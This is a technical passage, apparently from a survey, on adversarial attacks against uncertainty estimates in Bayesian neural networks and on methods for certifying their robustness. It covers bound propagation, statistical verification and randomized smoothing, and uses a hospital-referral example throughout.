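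Smith and Gal concluded that dropout networks were harder to fool than ordinary ones, though not a convincing defence. Their figures don't clearly support the first claim, because the basic iterative method changed the dropout network's answer for 90% of the photographs, compared with 76% without dropout.

### Errors in the 2018 experiment

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found that the cats-and-dogs result depended on mistakes in the code. The code cut off the noisy photographs' pixel values at 1 instead of 255, so these photographs all looked much the same and had very low epistemic uncertainty. It processed the ordinary, noisy and altered photographs in separate groups while one kind of layer was still in training mode, so a photograph's score could depend on its group. It also applied softmax twice when altering the images, which made the alterations weaker than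 intended.

After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. The corrected results overturn the main evidence that mutual information can detect adversarial examples, but they don't affect the argument about ambiguous digits.

### Alterations chosen with the detector in mind

A detector that catches standard alterations may miss alterations designed to avoid it. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) recount an early example in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. A 2017 detector based on dropout caught 96% of altered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. Other researchers then altered images specifically to evade the detector, and 98% of their images got past it, although the changes had to be notably larger.

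Feng and colleagues tested four Bayesian methods on sets in which half the images were altered. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network gets every ordinary image right and every altered one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the ordinary images first scores 12.5%. These are the results for alterations aimed at both the answer and the uncertainty:

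| Method | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60.2% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| Function-space variational inference | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

Function-space variational inference approximates the distribution over the network's outputs rather than over its weights. Rejecting images at random would have worked better in all but one case. Alterations meant only to change the network's answer were often enough to defeat the detector. On digits, they reduced dropout's score to 24.6%.

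Other recent results differ on whether such alterations raise or lower the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty was much higher on altered images that the network misclassified, but it didn't test alterations designed to keep the uncertainty low. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found the opposite for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Altering the images lowered the entropy of CLIP's predictions on most of the 16 datasets, so its wrong answers looked more certain.

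### Changing the uncertainty but not the answer

Altering an input can do harm without changing the predicted class. Suppose a hospital refers patients to a specialist when its classifier's estimated uncertainty is high. If the classifier wrongly labels a malignant lesion "benign" with high uncertainty, an alteration that only lowers the uncertainty estimate is enough to prevent the referral.

Ledda and colleagues found in 2023 that lowering only the uncertainty estimate is easier than causing a new error. Moving an image from one class to another takes it across a boundary where the ensemble members tend to disagree, so the uncertainty rises before it falls. If the prediction can stay the same, the image doesn't have to cross that boundary.

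They tested three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10, using the variance of the members' predictions as the epistemic measure and entropy as the aleatoric one. Each pixel could change by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Alterations that didn't have to change the answer lowered both measures more effectively than those that had to, and accuracy didn't fall. The variance dropped to around 10⁻⁶ for ensembles of five networks and to around 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout, which started at a comparable level.

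Ledda and colleagues therefore rank deep ensembles as the least robust of the methods they tested, although ensembles had performed best on blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs in the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues. The difference between the two variances may matter little in practice, since they correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.001 and 0.01, and a user would read either as near-perfect agreement.

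The same weakness affected the detection of unfamiliar images. In a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 and 900 CIFAR-100 photographs, all the methods initially identified many of the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images. After large enough alterations to those images, the methods rejected the familiar photographs before the unfamiliar ones. DUQ, which measures distance to the class centres, got worse after even small alterations, though larger alterations didn't reduce its accuracy on the accepted images to zero.

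In earlier work, *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered inputs to lower a model's confidence in its correct predictions and raise its confidence in incorrect ones. Every predicted label stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. With the largest changes they tried, about 20% of an EfficientNet classifier's most confident predictions were wrong. The attack requires knowing which predictions are correct, which limits its use on a large scale.

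Someone could also raise the uncertainty, so that the hospital's specialists receive more referrals than they can handle. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tested a small variational network on handwritten digits and found that raising the entropy was easier than lowering it. Small changes to the digits made the entropy nearly useless for distinguishing them from unfamiliar letters.

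By contrast, in a linear model with ten training examples, Arce and colleagues couldn't double the spread of the prediction for a point among the training data without moving the point far from the data. So Bayesian uncertainty estimates aren't necessarily easy to mislead. How easy it is depends on how sharply the model's uncertainty can change over a short distance.

### Would a better posterior help?

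Smith and Gal hoped that better approximations of the posterior would make networks harder to fool. The results of Feng and colleagues partly support this. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful approximation, had the highest scores in the table, but its score on clothing was worse than random rejection. Its network had only about 100,000 weights because larger ones would have taken too much computation. It also had no advantage in accuracy. It classified 0.6% of altered digits correctly, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network.

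Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, gave a theoretical reason for optimism. Many ways of altering images rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Carbone and colleagues proved that for an idealised Bayesian network, this gradient averages to zero over the posterior at almost every real input. Their proof makes these assumptions:

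- The network is infinitely wide, has an infinite amount of training data and has finished training.
- The members come from the true posterior, and the prior doesn't favour any of the networks that fit the data.
- The real inputs form a smooth surface within the space of all possible inputs.

Under these conditions, the plausible networks can differ only away from the surface on which real inputs lie. For every network whose loss rises as an image leaves the surface in one direction, there is an equally plausible network whose loss rises in the opposite direction, so their gradients cancel in the average. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extends the result to Gaussian processes and points out that the average can be protected even if the individual networks are vulnerable.

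The loss can change near x* even if its gradient at x* is zero. Suppose moving an image a distance d off the surface gives two networks losses of (1 + d)² and (1 − d)². At d = 0 their slopes are 2 and −2, which cancel, but the average loss is 1 + d², which grows in both directions. The theorem also doesn't cover alterations found without gradients, and it concerns the loss of the prediction, not the uncertainty estimate. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to the ideal.

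Their experiments seemed to show that real networks were close enough for the theorem to describe them. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, accuracy on altered digits was still 97%. Feng and colleagues found numerical errors in this code too, which had set many of the gradients to zero. After correcting the errors, they measured an accuracy of 2.2%, but they appear to have allowed changes three times as large, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. On images of clothing, both groups used the same limit on the size of the changes but different networks, and accuracy was 83% in the original study and 6.7% in the later one. Feng and colleagues dispute the evidence that the theorem describes networks of practical size, but not the theorem itself.

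### What adversarial training does to the estimate

Adversarial training is the standard defence against altered inputs. The developer alters examples during training and teaches the network to give the correct answer anyway. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, asked whether this also protects the uncertainty estimate.

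For two classes, they proved that it makes a network less confident. If the true probability of a class is z, ordinary training with unlimited data leads to a prediction of z. If alterations can shift the network's probability by up to β, adversarial training leads instead to

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the network predicts 0.82, and its entropy is 0.68 bits instead of 0.47. An attacker who wants to make the network look certain must then reduce the entropy by more. Adversarial training also makes it harder to raise the uncertainty, because with two classes the entropy is highest at the boundary between them, and the training makes that boundary harder to reach. The proof assumes that training reaches an equilibrium between the network and the alterations, which may not happen in practice.

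They then tested 23 publicly available networks that other researchers had adversarially trained. For each image, they measured the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that alterations could produce. For the CIFAR-10 networks, excluding one with an unreliable result, the average difference ranged from 0.34 to 0.92. (With natural logarithms, the maximum entropy for ten classes is 2.3.) Alterations could still change the uncertainty estimates considerably, but the study didn't include ordinary networks for comparison.

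The added protection worsens calibration. Most of the networks were underconfident on unaltered images. The most underconfident CIFAR-10 network was right 86% of the time, but its confidence was about 39 percentage points too low on average. If a hospital used a network this underconfident and referred every patient whose prediction had less than 96% confidence, it would send nearly everyone to a specialist.

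All six networks tested became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, one of them much more than the others. For five networks, the AUROC for distinguishing new CIFAR-100 classes from CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35. All these tests used the entropy of a single network, so they don't show whether adversarial training would protect an uncertainty estimate based on disagreement between ensemble members.

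*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that alterations aimed at the entropy exposed poor calibration in an adversarially trained network that was nominally robust to standard alterations. Training that targets the uncertainty directly may work better, since it reduced the drop in entropy on altered images in the CLIP study.

Feng and colleagues point out another problem with combining adversarial training and a Bayesian network. The altered examples change the training data, so the result no longer approximates the posterior for the original data. The members might be harder to mislead, but their disagreement would no longer measure uncertainty under that posterior.

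### The inputs next to x*

A low uncertainty at x* doesn't rule out a misleading input nearby, and there are too many nearby inputs to check one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of the image.

Checking a random sample of nearby versions of an input can be falsely reassuring. Feng and colleagues also replaced the altered half of their test images with images containing random noise of a similar size. With these images, the average accuracy was at least 97.9% for every method and dataset, compared with 17.5% to 60.2% for the alterations in the table. An auditor who sampled noisy versions of a patient's photograph would probably have found nothing wrong. The hospital would need a certified bound, a mathematical proof that covers the whole neighbourhood, to rule out every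 misleading version.

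## Guarantees over a whole neighbourhood

To prove that no small alteration can mislead a classifier, someone first has to specify which alterations count and which outputs are acceptable. The inputs that the proof must cover make up the neighbourhood, T. For a photograph, a fixed radius, ε, usually limits the change to each pixel value:

T = {x : |x_j − x*_j| ≤ ε for every pixel j}

The safe set, S, consists of the acceptable outputs. If the hospital wants to rule out alterations that turn "benign" into "malignant", S consists of the outputs in which "benign" has the higher score. For a drug dose, S could be every dose within 2 mg of the recommended one.

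A network with fixed weights is safe if it maps every input in T into S. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) notes that deciding even this is NP-complete in general, so the running time of every known exact method can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. In a Bayesian neural network the weights are uncertain too, so one can ask whether the individual networks are safe or whether their average is.

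### Probabilistic safety and decision robustness

Probabilistic safety is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on the whole neighbourhood:

P_safe(T, S) = P(f_w(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T), with w drawn from p(w | D)

Decision robustness concerns the decision ŷ(x) that the user makes from the averaged prediction. For a classifier, this is the class with the highest average probability, and for a dose it is the average dose. The decision is robust if

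ŷ(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T

A network that is safe on all of T is also safe at any single x in T, so Wicker and colleagues obtain this limit:

P_safe(T, S) ≤ min over x ∈ T of P(f_w(x) ∈ S)

The two sides can differ by almost 1. Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally likely networks, and T contains ten versions of a photograph of a benign lesion. Each network gives "benign" a probability of 0.05 on one version, a different version for each network, and 0.95 on the other nine. Nine of the ten networks predict "benign" on any given version, so each version is safe with probability 0.9. But every network fails on one version in T, so probabilistic safety is 0. With 1,000 networks and 1,000 versions, each version would be safe with probability 0.999 and probabilistic safety would still be 0.

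The average probability of "benign" is (9 × 0.95 + 0.05)/10 = 0.86 on every version, so a hospital that acts on the average makes the right decision on all ten. A hospital that drew a single network and used it for every patient could get some of them wrong.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose 60% of the networks give "benign" a probability of 0.51 everywhere in T and the other 40% give it 0.01. Probabilistic safety is 0.6, but the average probability is 0.31, so the decision is "malignant". A stricter safe set prevents this. Wicker and colleagues show that if S requires the probability of "benign" to exceed a, the average is at least a × P_safe everywhere in T. With a = 0.9 and P_safe = 0.8, the average can't fall below 0.72.

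### Proving that a box of weights is safe

Nobody can check the networks in a continuous posterior one at a time. The 2020 method of Wicker and colleagues checks them in boxes:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Put a box around it by letting every weight vary by a fixed amount in both directions.
3. Compute limits on the output that hold for all inputs in T and all weights in the box.
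4. Keep the box if the limits lie inside S.
5. Repeat, then add up the posterior probability of the boxes kept, counting any overlap once.

Every network in these boxes is safe, so the total is a certified lower bound on probabilistic safety. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* adds an upper bound by finding boxes in which every network is unsafe and subtracting their probability from 1.

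Step 3 can use interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range. Take a hidden unit with two inputs and these ranges:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Its weight | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second input | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Its weight | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.1 |

The product of two ranges always has its extremes at the corners, so four multiplications are enough. The first product runs from 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40 to 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. The corners of the second are −0.05, −0.15, −0.03 and −0.09, so it runs from −0.15 to −0.03. Adding the lowest values and then the highest gives

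0.40 − 0.15 + 0 = 0.25 and 0.72 − 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.79

The activation function max(0, a) leaves this range unchanged because every value in it is already positive. Suppose the last layer multiplies the result by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and adds a constant between −0.1 and 0 to give the score for "benign" minus the score for "malignant". The output then lies between 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.125 and 1.1 × 0.79 = 0.869. It is always positive, so every network in the box classifies every input in T as "benign".

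These ranges are often wider than necessary because interval propagation does not track how quantities depend on one another. If two units both output the same value x, between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but interval propagation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The excess accumulates from layer to layer.

Linear bound propagation keeps more of the dependence. It bounds each unit from above and below by linear functions of the input and the weights, so x − x cancels. Products of an uncertain weight W and an uncertain value z need an extra step, because they aren't linear. If W_L and z_L are their lowest values, then (W − W_L)(z − z_L) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

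Wz ≥ W_L z + W z_L − W_L z_L

The right-hand side is linear in W and z. A similar inequality gives the upper limit. On a collision-avoidance network, Wicker and colleagues found that linear propagation took about five times as long as interval propagation but gave slightly tighter bounds.

Both methods are sound but incomplete. The box is safe if the limits lie inside S, but limits that extend outside S don't prove it unsafe, because they may be too wide. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary networks, where loose bounds can make a robust input look non-robust.

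The boxes also give bounds on the averaged prediction. For the lower bound, the method finds the lowest probability that any network in each box gives to "benign" anywhere in T. It weights these values by the boxes' posterior probabilities and adds them up, counting networks outside the boxes as zero. If the boxes hold 60% of the posterior and the lowest value in each is 0.9, the averaged prediction is at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This bound can also be pessimistic, because different boxes can have their worst cases at different inputs. Each of the ten networks above has a lowest value of 0.05, so the bound is 0.05, although the true minimum of the averaged prediction is 0.86.

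### How much of the posterior the boxes cover

The lower bound on probabilistic safety can't exceed the share of the posterior that the boxes cover, and in a large network that share can be tiny. Suppose the weights are independent and a box extends three standard deviations either side of the mean for each one. Each weight falls inside its range with probability 0.9973. With 1,000 weights, the probability that they all do is 0.9973^1000, or about 0.07. With 10,000 weights, it is about two in a trillion.

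Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use this calculation to argue that drawing more boxes of a fixed size can't solve the problem, since the number needed grows exponentially. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* estimates that the number grows only with the square of the number of hidden units. For boxes of a fixed width, the arithmetic supports Batten and colleagues. With 10,000 weights, covering the posterior would take more than 500 billion boxes, even if each covered as much of it as the central box does.

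They also found an error in the code that accompanied the 2020 paper. Suppose there are two weights, each equally likely to be low or high, and the method has proved two boxes safe, one with both weights low and one with both high. Each box has a probability of 0.25, so the correct total is 0.5. The code instead treated each weight separately. The boxes cover both the low and the high range of each weight, so the code calculated a probability of 1 for each and multiplied them to get 1. The method was correct, but the published safety values were overestimates, and the error can become enormous with thousands of weights.

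As a remedy, Batten and colleagues propose starting with a small version of each box, proving it safe, then enlarging it and trying again until the proof fails. A second version of the method uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to extend the box further in directions that seem harmless. The table gives the average certified lower bound on probabilistic safety, with the code corrected and the same number of propagation runs for each method. Most of the networks classify handwritten digits, and the last classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

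| Network | Accuracy | Radius ε | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 128 units | 96% | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 layer, 512 units | 94% | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 layers, 256 units each | 92% | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 layers, 512 units each | 82% | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 layers, 1,024 units each | 68% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
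| CIFAR-10 network | 72% | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

Growing the boxes helps a great deal in the one-layer networks but much less in the two-layer ones. In the last row, the radius is zero, so the neighbourhood contains only the original photograph, and even there the method could certify only about a third of the posterior on average. The digit networks in the table have unusually narrow posteriors, with a standard deviation of around 0.00001 for each weight, so their members are nearly identical. A posterior this narrow is easier to certify, but comparing its members reveals little about epistemic uncertainty.

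### Counting safe networks instead

A statistical approach avoids the boxes. Cardelli and colleagues proposed in 2019 to draw networks from the posterior, verify each one separately over the whole of T, and use the share that are safe as an estimate of probabilistic safety. Each drawn network has fixed weights, so existing verification methods apply to it. The sampling error is the only new source of doubt, and a standard inequality limits it. For the estimate to be within θ of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ, it is enough to draw

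n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

networks. Cardelli and colleagues set both θ and γ to 0.075, which requires 292 networks, or fewer when the true probability is near 0 or 1. The result is then within 7.5 percentage points of the truth with a probability of at least 92.5%. Michelmore and co-authors applied a statistical approach of this kind to self-driving control, also in 2019.

The number of networks needed doesn't depend on how many weights each one has, which is a large advantage over the boxes. Lowering γ, the chance that the bound is wrong, from 7.5% to one in a million raises the number only from 292 to about 1,290. Narrowing the margin θ requires many more networks, about 29,200 for a margin of 0.75 points. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* objects that a bound with a chance of being wrong may not be enough where safety is critical, whereas a certified bound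 holds for certain. But the posterior is itself an approximation, so it isn't clear how much a hospital gains from being certain about it rather than 99.9999% confident.

Verifying each network is the harder part. Cardelli and colleagues could do this only for small regions of the digit images, because their verification method didn't scale to whole images. For larger tests, including a traffic-sign network with over four million weights, they replaced verification with standard attacks and counted the networks that withstood them. A network that withstands a particular attack may still fail elsewhere in T, so those figures aren't guarantees for the neighbourhood.

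Their results also depended on how they obtained the posterior. As the neighbourhood grew, probabilistic safety fell gradually with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but dropped sharply from near 1 to near 0 with Monte Carlo dropout, as if all the networks failed together. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout may underestimate the uncertainty about the model.

A deep ensemble or a set of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples needs no sampling estimate. If the hospital treats its ten networks as the whole posterior, it can verify all ten, and the share proved safe is a certified lower bound on probabilistic safety. If seven pass, the ensemble's probabilistic safety is at least 0.7.

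### Collision avoidance and traffic signs

The largest set of results in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* comes from a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The system consists of 40 small Bayesian networks, each with one hidden layer of 125 units, which choose between "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The paper divides the space of possible encounters into about 1.8 million regions and computes bounds on probabilistic safety for each. Here S is the set of outputs in which the correct advice has the highest score.

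They reported that 74.0% of the regions were safe, with a probabilistic safety above 0.98, and 20.6% were unsafe, with a value below 0.05. They couldn't classify about 6%. Strong turns had the lowest share of regions certified safe, at 53% to 55%, perhaps because the training data contained fewer examples of them. The system's accuracy was 92%, and the researchers concluded that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. That figure is 92% minus 74%, so it includes regions they couldn't classify.

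These percentages shouldn't count as proofs about the posterior, because they are inconsistent with the stated settings. Those settings were five boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations from its centre. A weight falls inside such a range with probability at most 0.988, so with 1,000 independent weights, five boxes hold less than 0.01% of the posterior. The networks have more than 1,000 weights, so no valid calculation with these settings could give a lower bound above 0.98 or an upper bound below 0.05. Either the actual settings differed or the calculation overstated the coverage. The division into safe and unsafe regions may still describe the networks that the researchers sampled.

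The second case concerned two kinds of German traffic sign, a speed limit and a roadworks warning. Ordinary Bayesian training produced a convolutional network with 98% accuracy, but the researchers couldn't certify its behaviour on any image they tested. They then trained the network with a loss that accounts for the worst case in a neighbourhood, and reported certified correct decisions for about 54% of 250 test images, with pixel changes of up to 2/255. But accuracy fell to 72%, which they considered too low for real use. The boxes here covered even less of the network's 471,000 weights, so the same caveat applies to the 54%, though not to the failure to certify the more accurate network.

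A hospital could face the same choice between a classifier that is usually right but can't be certified and one that is easier to certify but makes many more mistakes. If adversarial alterations are rare, the second classifier might harm far more patients.

### Certifying that a network stays uncertain

By choosing S differently, researchers can also try to prove that a network stays uncertain. If the hospital wants its classifier to remain unsure about a photograph of a carpet, S can contain every output in which no class has a probability above a threshold τ:

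S = {p : p_k ≤ τ for every class k}

If the averaged prediction stays in S throughout T, nobody can make the network confident by altering the carpet within the allowed limits. This guarantee addresses attacks that lower an uncertainty estimate, at least when the estimate is based on the largest probability, but the guarantee doesn't bound the disagreement between members.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* tested this by giving 1,000 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network's confidence never exceeded about 0.25 on the unaltered pictures. The paper reported that no alteration with a radius of up to 0.06 could raise the confidence above a threshold of 0.4. It could give no guarantee at a radius of 0.10.

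The networks outside the boxes could all give the class a probability of 1, so an upper bound on the average can be below 0.4 only if the boxes hold at least 60% of the posterior. The digit network has about 100,000 weights, and the stated settings were again five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations, which would hold a negligible share of the posterior. A single box would need to extend about 4.7 standard deviations in both directions to hold 60% comfortably. The reported radius of 0.06 is therefore better evidence about the sampled networks than about the whole posterior.

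The traffic-sign network reportedly stayed uncertain throughout the neighbourhoods of 398 of 400 random-noise images, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs. The threshold for the largest probability was 0.55, and with two classes that probability is always at least 0.5. A network that gave nearly equal probabilities to every image would pass this test perfectly, so a certificate of uncertainty is useful only if the same network is confident on ordinary signs.

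### Bounding the average layer by layer

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) bounds the averaged prediction directly, which avoids boxes around whole networks. To see why this helps, suppose the output is wx, with x = 1 and a weight w that has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0.5, but a method that looks for the worst weight within three standard deviations gets a range from −2.5 to 3.5.

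BNN-DP works backwards through the network. It starts with V_K(z), the last layer's output for input z, averaged over that layer's weights. It then averages V_K over the preceding layer's weights to get V_(K−1), and so on back to V_0(x), the averaged prediction at x. Each step involves only one layer's weights, provided the layers are independent under the posterior, as they are in mean-field variational inference. The functions are still too complicated to compute exactly, so BNN-DP bounds each one above and below with piecewise-linear functions. It also accounts for the far tails of the Gaussians, so the bounds hold for the whole posterior.

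Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with a 2021 method that cuts off each weight's distribution at a fixed number of standard deviations. That method ignores the networks beyond the cut-off. In a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, a cut-off of three standard deviations excludes 99.9% of the posterior. The table shows the average radius within which each method could certify that the decision stays the same. The last column converts BNN-DP's radius into steps of 1/255, the smallest change in an ordinary digital image, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1.

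| Data and network | BNN-DP | Cut-off at 3 standard deviations | BNN-DP, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 hidden layer of 64 units | 0.0150 | 0.0102 | 3.8 |
| Digits, 3 hidden layers of 256 units | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.5 |
| Clothing, 1 convolutional and 1 hidden layer | 0.00065 | 0.00122 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 0.00007 | 0.00010 | 0.02 |

BNN-DP certified larger radii than the cut-off method for the fully connected networks, while covering the whole posterior. On the digits, it took about 15 seconds on average instead of about 800. The cut-off method certified larger radii for the convolutional networks, but Adams and colleagues attribute this to the growing share of the posterior it ignores.

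The last column shows that both methods are far from practical use on photographs. A radius of 0.02 steps contains no other digital image, because the smallest possible change to a pixel is one whole step. A proof for that radius covers nearby real-valued inputs but none of the hospital's altered photographs.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes a different route that doesn't require looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published its best-known guarantee in 2019. The user adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs many noisy copies through the classifier, and takes the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. If p is above 0.5, no alteration of the photograph with a total length below

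R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and altering the photograph moves the cloud. The classifier answers "benign" in a region that contains a share p of the original cloud. Moving the cloud reduces this share the most if the region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. A flat boundary with a share p of the cloud on one side lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre, so more than half of the cloud stays in the "benign" region until the centre has moved that far.

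With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, this allows a change of about 82 steps to one value or about 1.5 steps to every value. The neighbourhood here is a ball, not a box, so its radius isn't directly comparable with those in the tables.

Cardelli and colleagues group this work with techniques that assume a distribution over inputs, and object that adversarial examples may occupy too small a part of the input space for such techniques to find. The objection applies to tests that only count failures on noisy images, but smoothing uses the noise to derive a guarantee that covers every input in the ball, however rare.

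But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the hospital has to use the majority answer for every patient, and the noise can hide details that matter for the diagnosis. The guarantee is also statistical in practice, because the user has to estimate p from samples. If the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies "benign", p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62 for σ = 0.25. Each patient then requires 1,000 forward passes, or 10,000 with an ensemble of ten.

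Smoothing can also protect an uncertainty estimate. Take any score between 0 and 1, such as the entropy or mutual information in bits for two classes, and let H(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. If an alteration has length d, then

H(x) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(H(x*)) − d/σ)

Suppose the average entropy is 0.9 bits and σ is 0.25. An alteration of length 0.1 can't reduce the average below 0.81 bits. If the hospital refers every patient whose average entropy is above 0.8 bits, nobody can prevent this referral with an alteration of that size. The same reasoning gives an upper limit, which restricts attempts to overload the specialists. The bound doesn't show whether 0.9 was a good estimate.

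### Attempts to reach larger networks

Batten and colleagues say larger Bayesian networks are hard to certify because each box covers less of the posterior and the limits on the output get looser. Better verification methods for ordinary networks could help tighten the limits, but some don't transfer directly because they assume each layer multiplies its inputs by known numbers. In a Bayesian network, an unknown weight multiplies a value that depends on other unknown weights, and exact methods built for linear constraints can't handle these products.

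Recent work improves several parts of the process. *BaB-prob* (2025) applies branch and bound to probabilistic verification, splitting a problem that is too hard to bound well into smaller cases according to the values entering the hidden units. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses probabilistic methods to tighten linear bounds. *Cascading Robustness Verification* aims to narrow the range that must contain the true share of robust inputs, with less computation.

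Another approach is to train networks to be easier to certify, as in the traffic-sign experiment. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* extends this to variational autoencoders, in which the compressed version of an input is a random draw. It reduces the random network to a set of ordinary ones, for which certified training already exists. None of this removes the first difficulty, the shrinking share of the posterior in each box.

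### A valid proof and a wrong diagnosis

A network can be provably stable and still wrong. If every network in the posterior has learned the same labelling error, probabilistic safety can be 1 for a wrong diagnosis. The researchers in the collision-avoidance study knew the correct advice and could use it to define S, but nobody knows the correct diagnosis for a new patient, so S has to be defined around the network's own prediction. This kind of proof uses no labels beyond those in the training data, whereas conformal coverage at least depends on the correct diagnoses of earlier patients.

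The proof also takes the posterior as given. Where a mean-field network is overconfident, as it can be about the dose for a forty-year-old, its members make similar predictions, which makes a high probabilistic safety easier to prove. A better approximation with more varied predictions would get a lower value for the same patient.

The proof covers only the inputs in T. A radius of 0.025 allows each pixel to change by about six steps out of 255, which is too little to cover even a slight movement of the camera.
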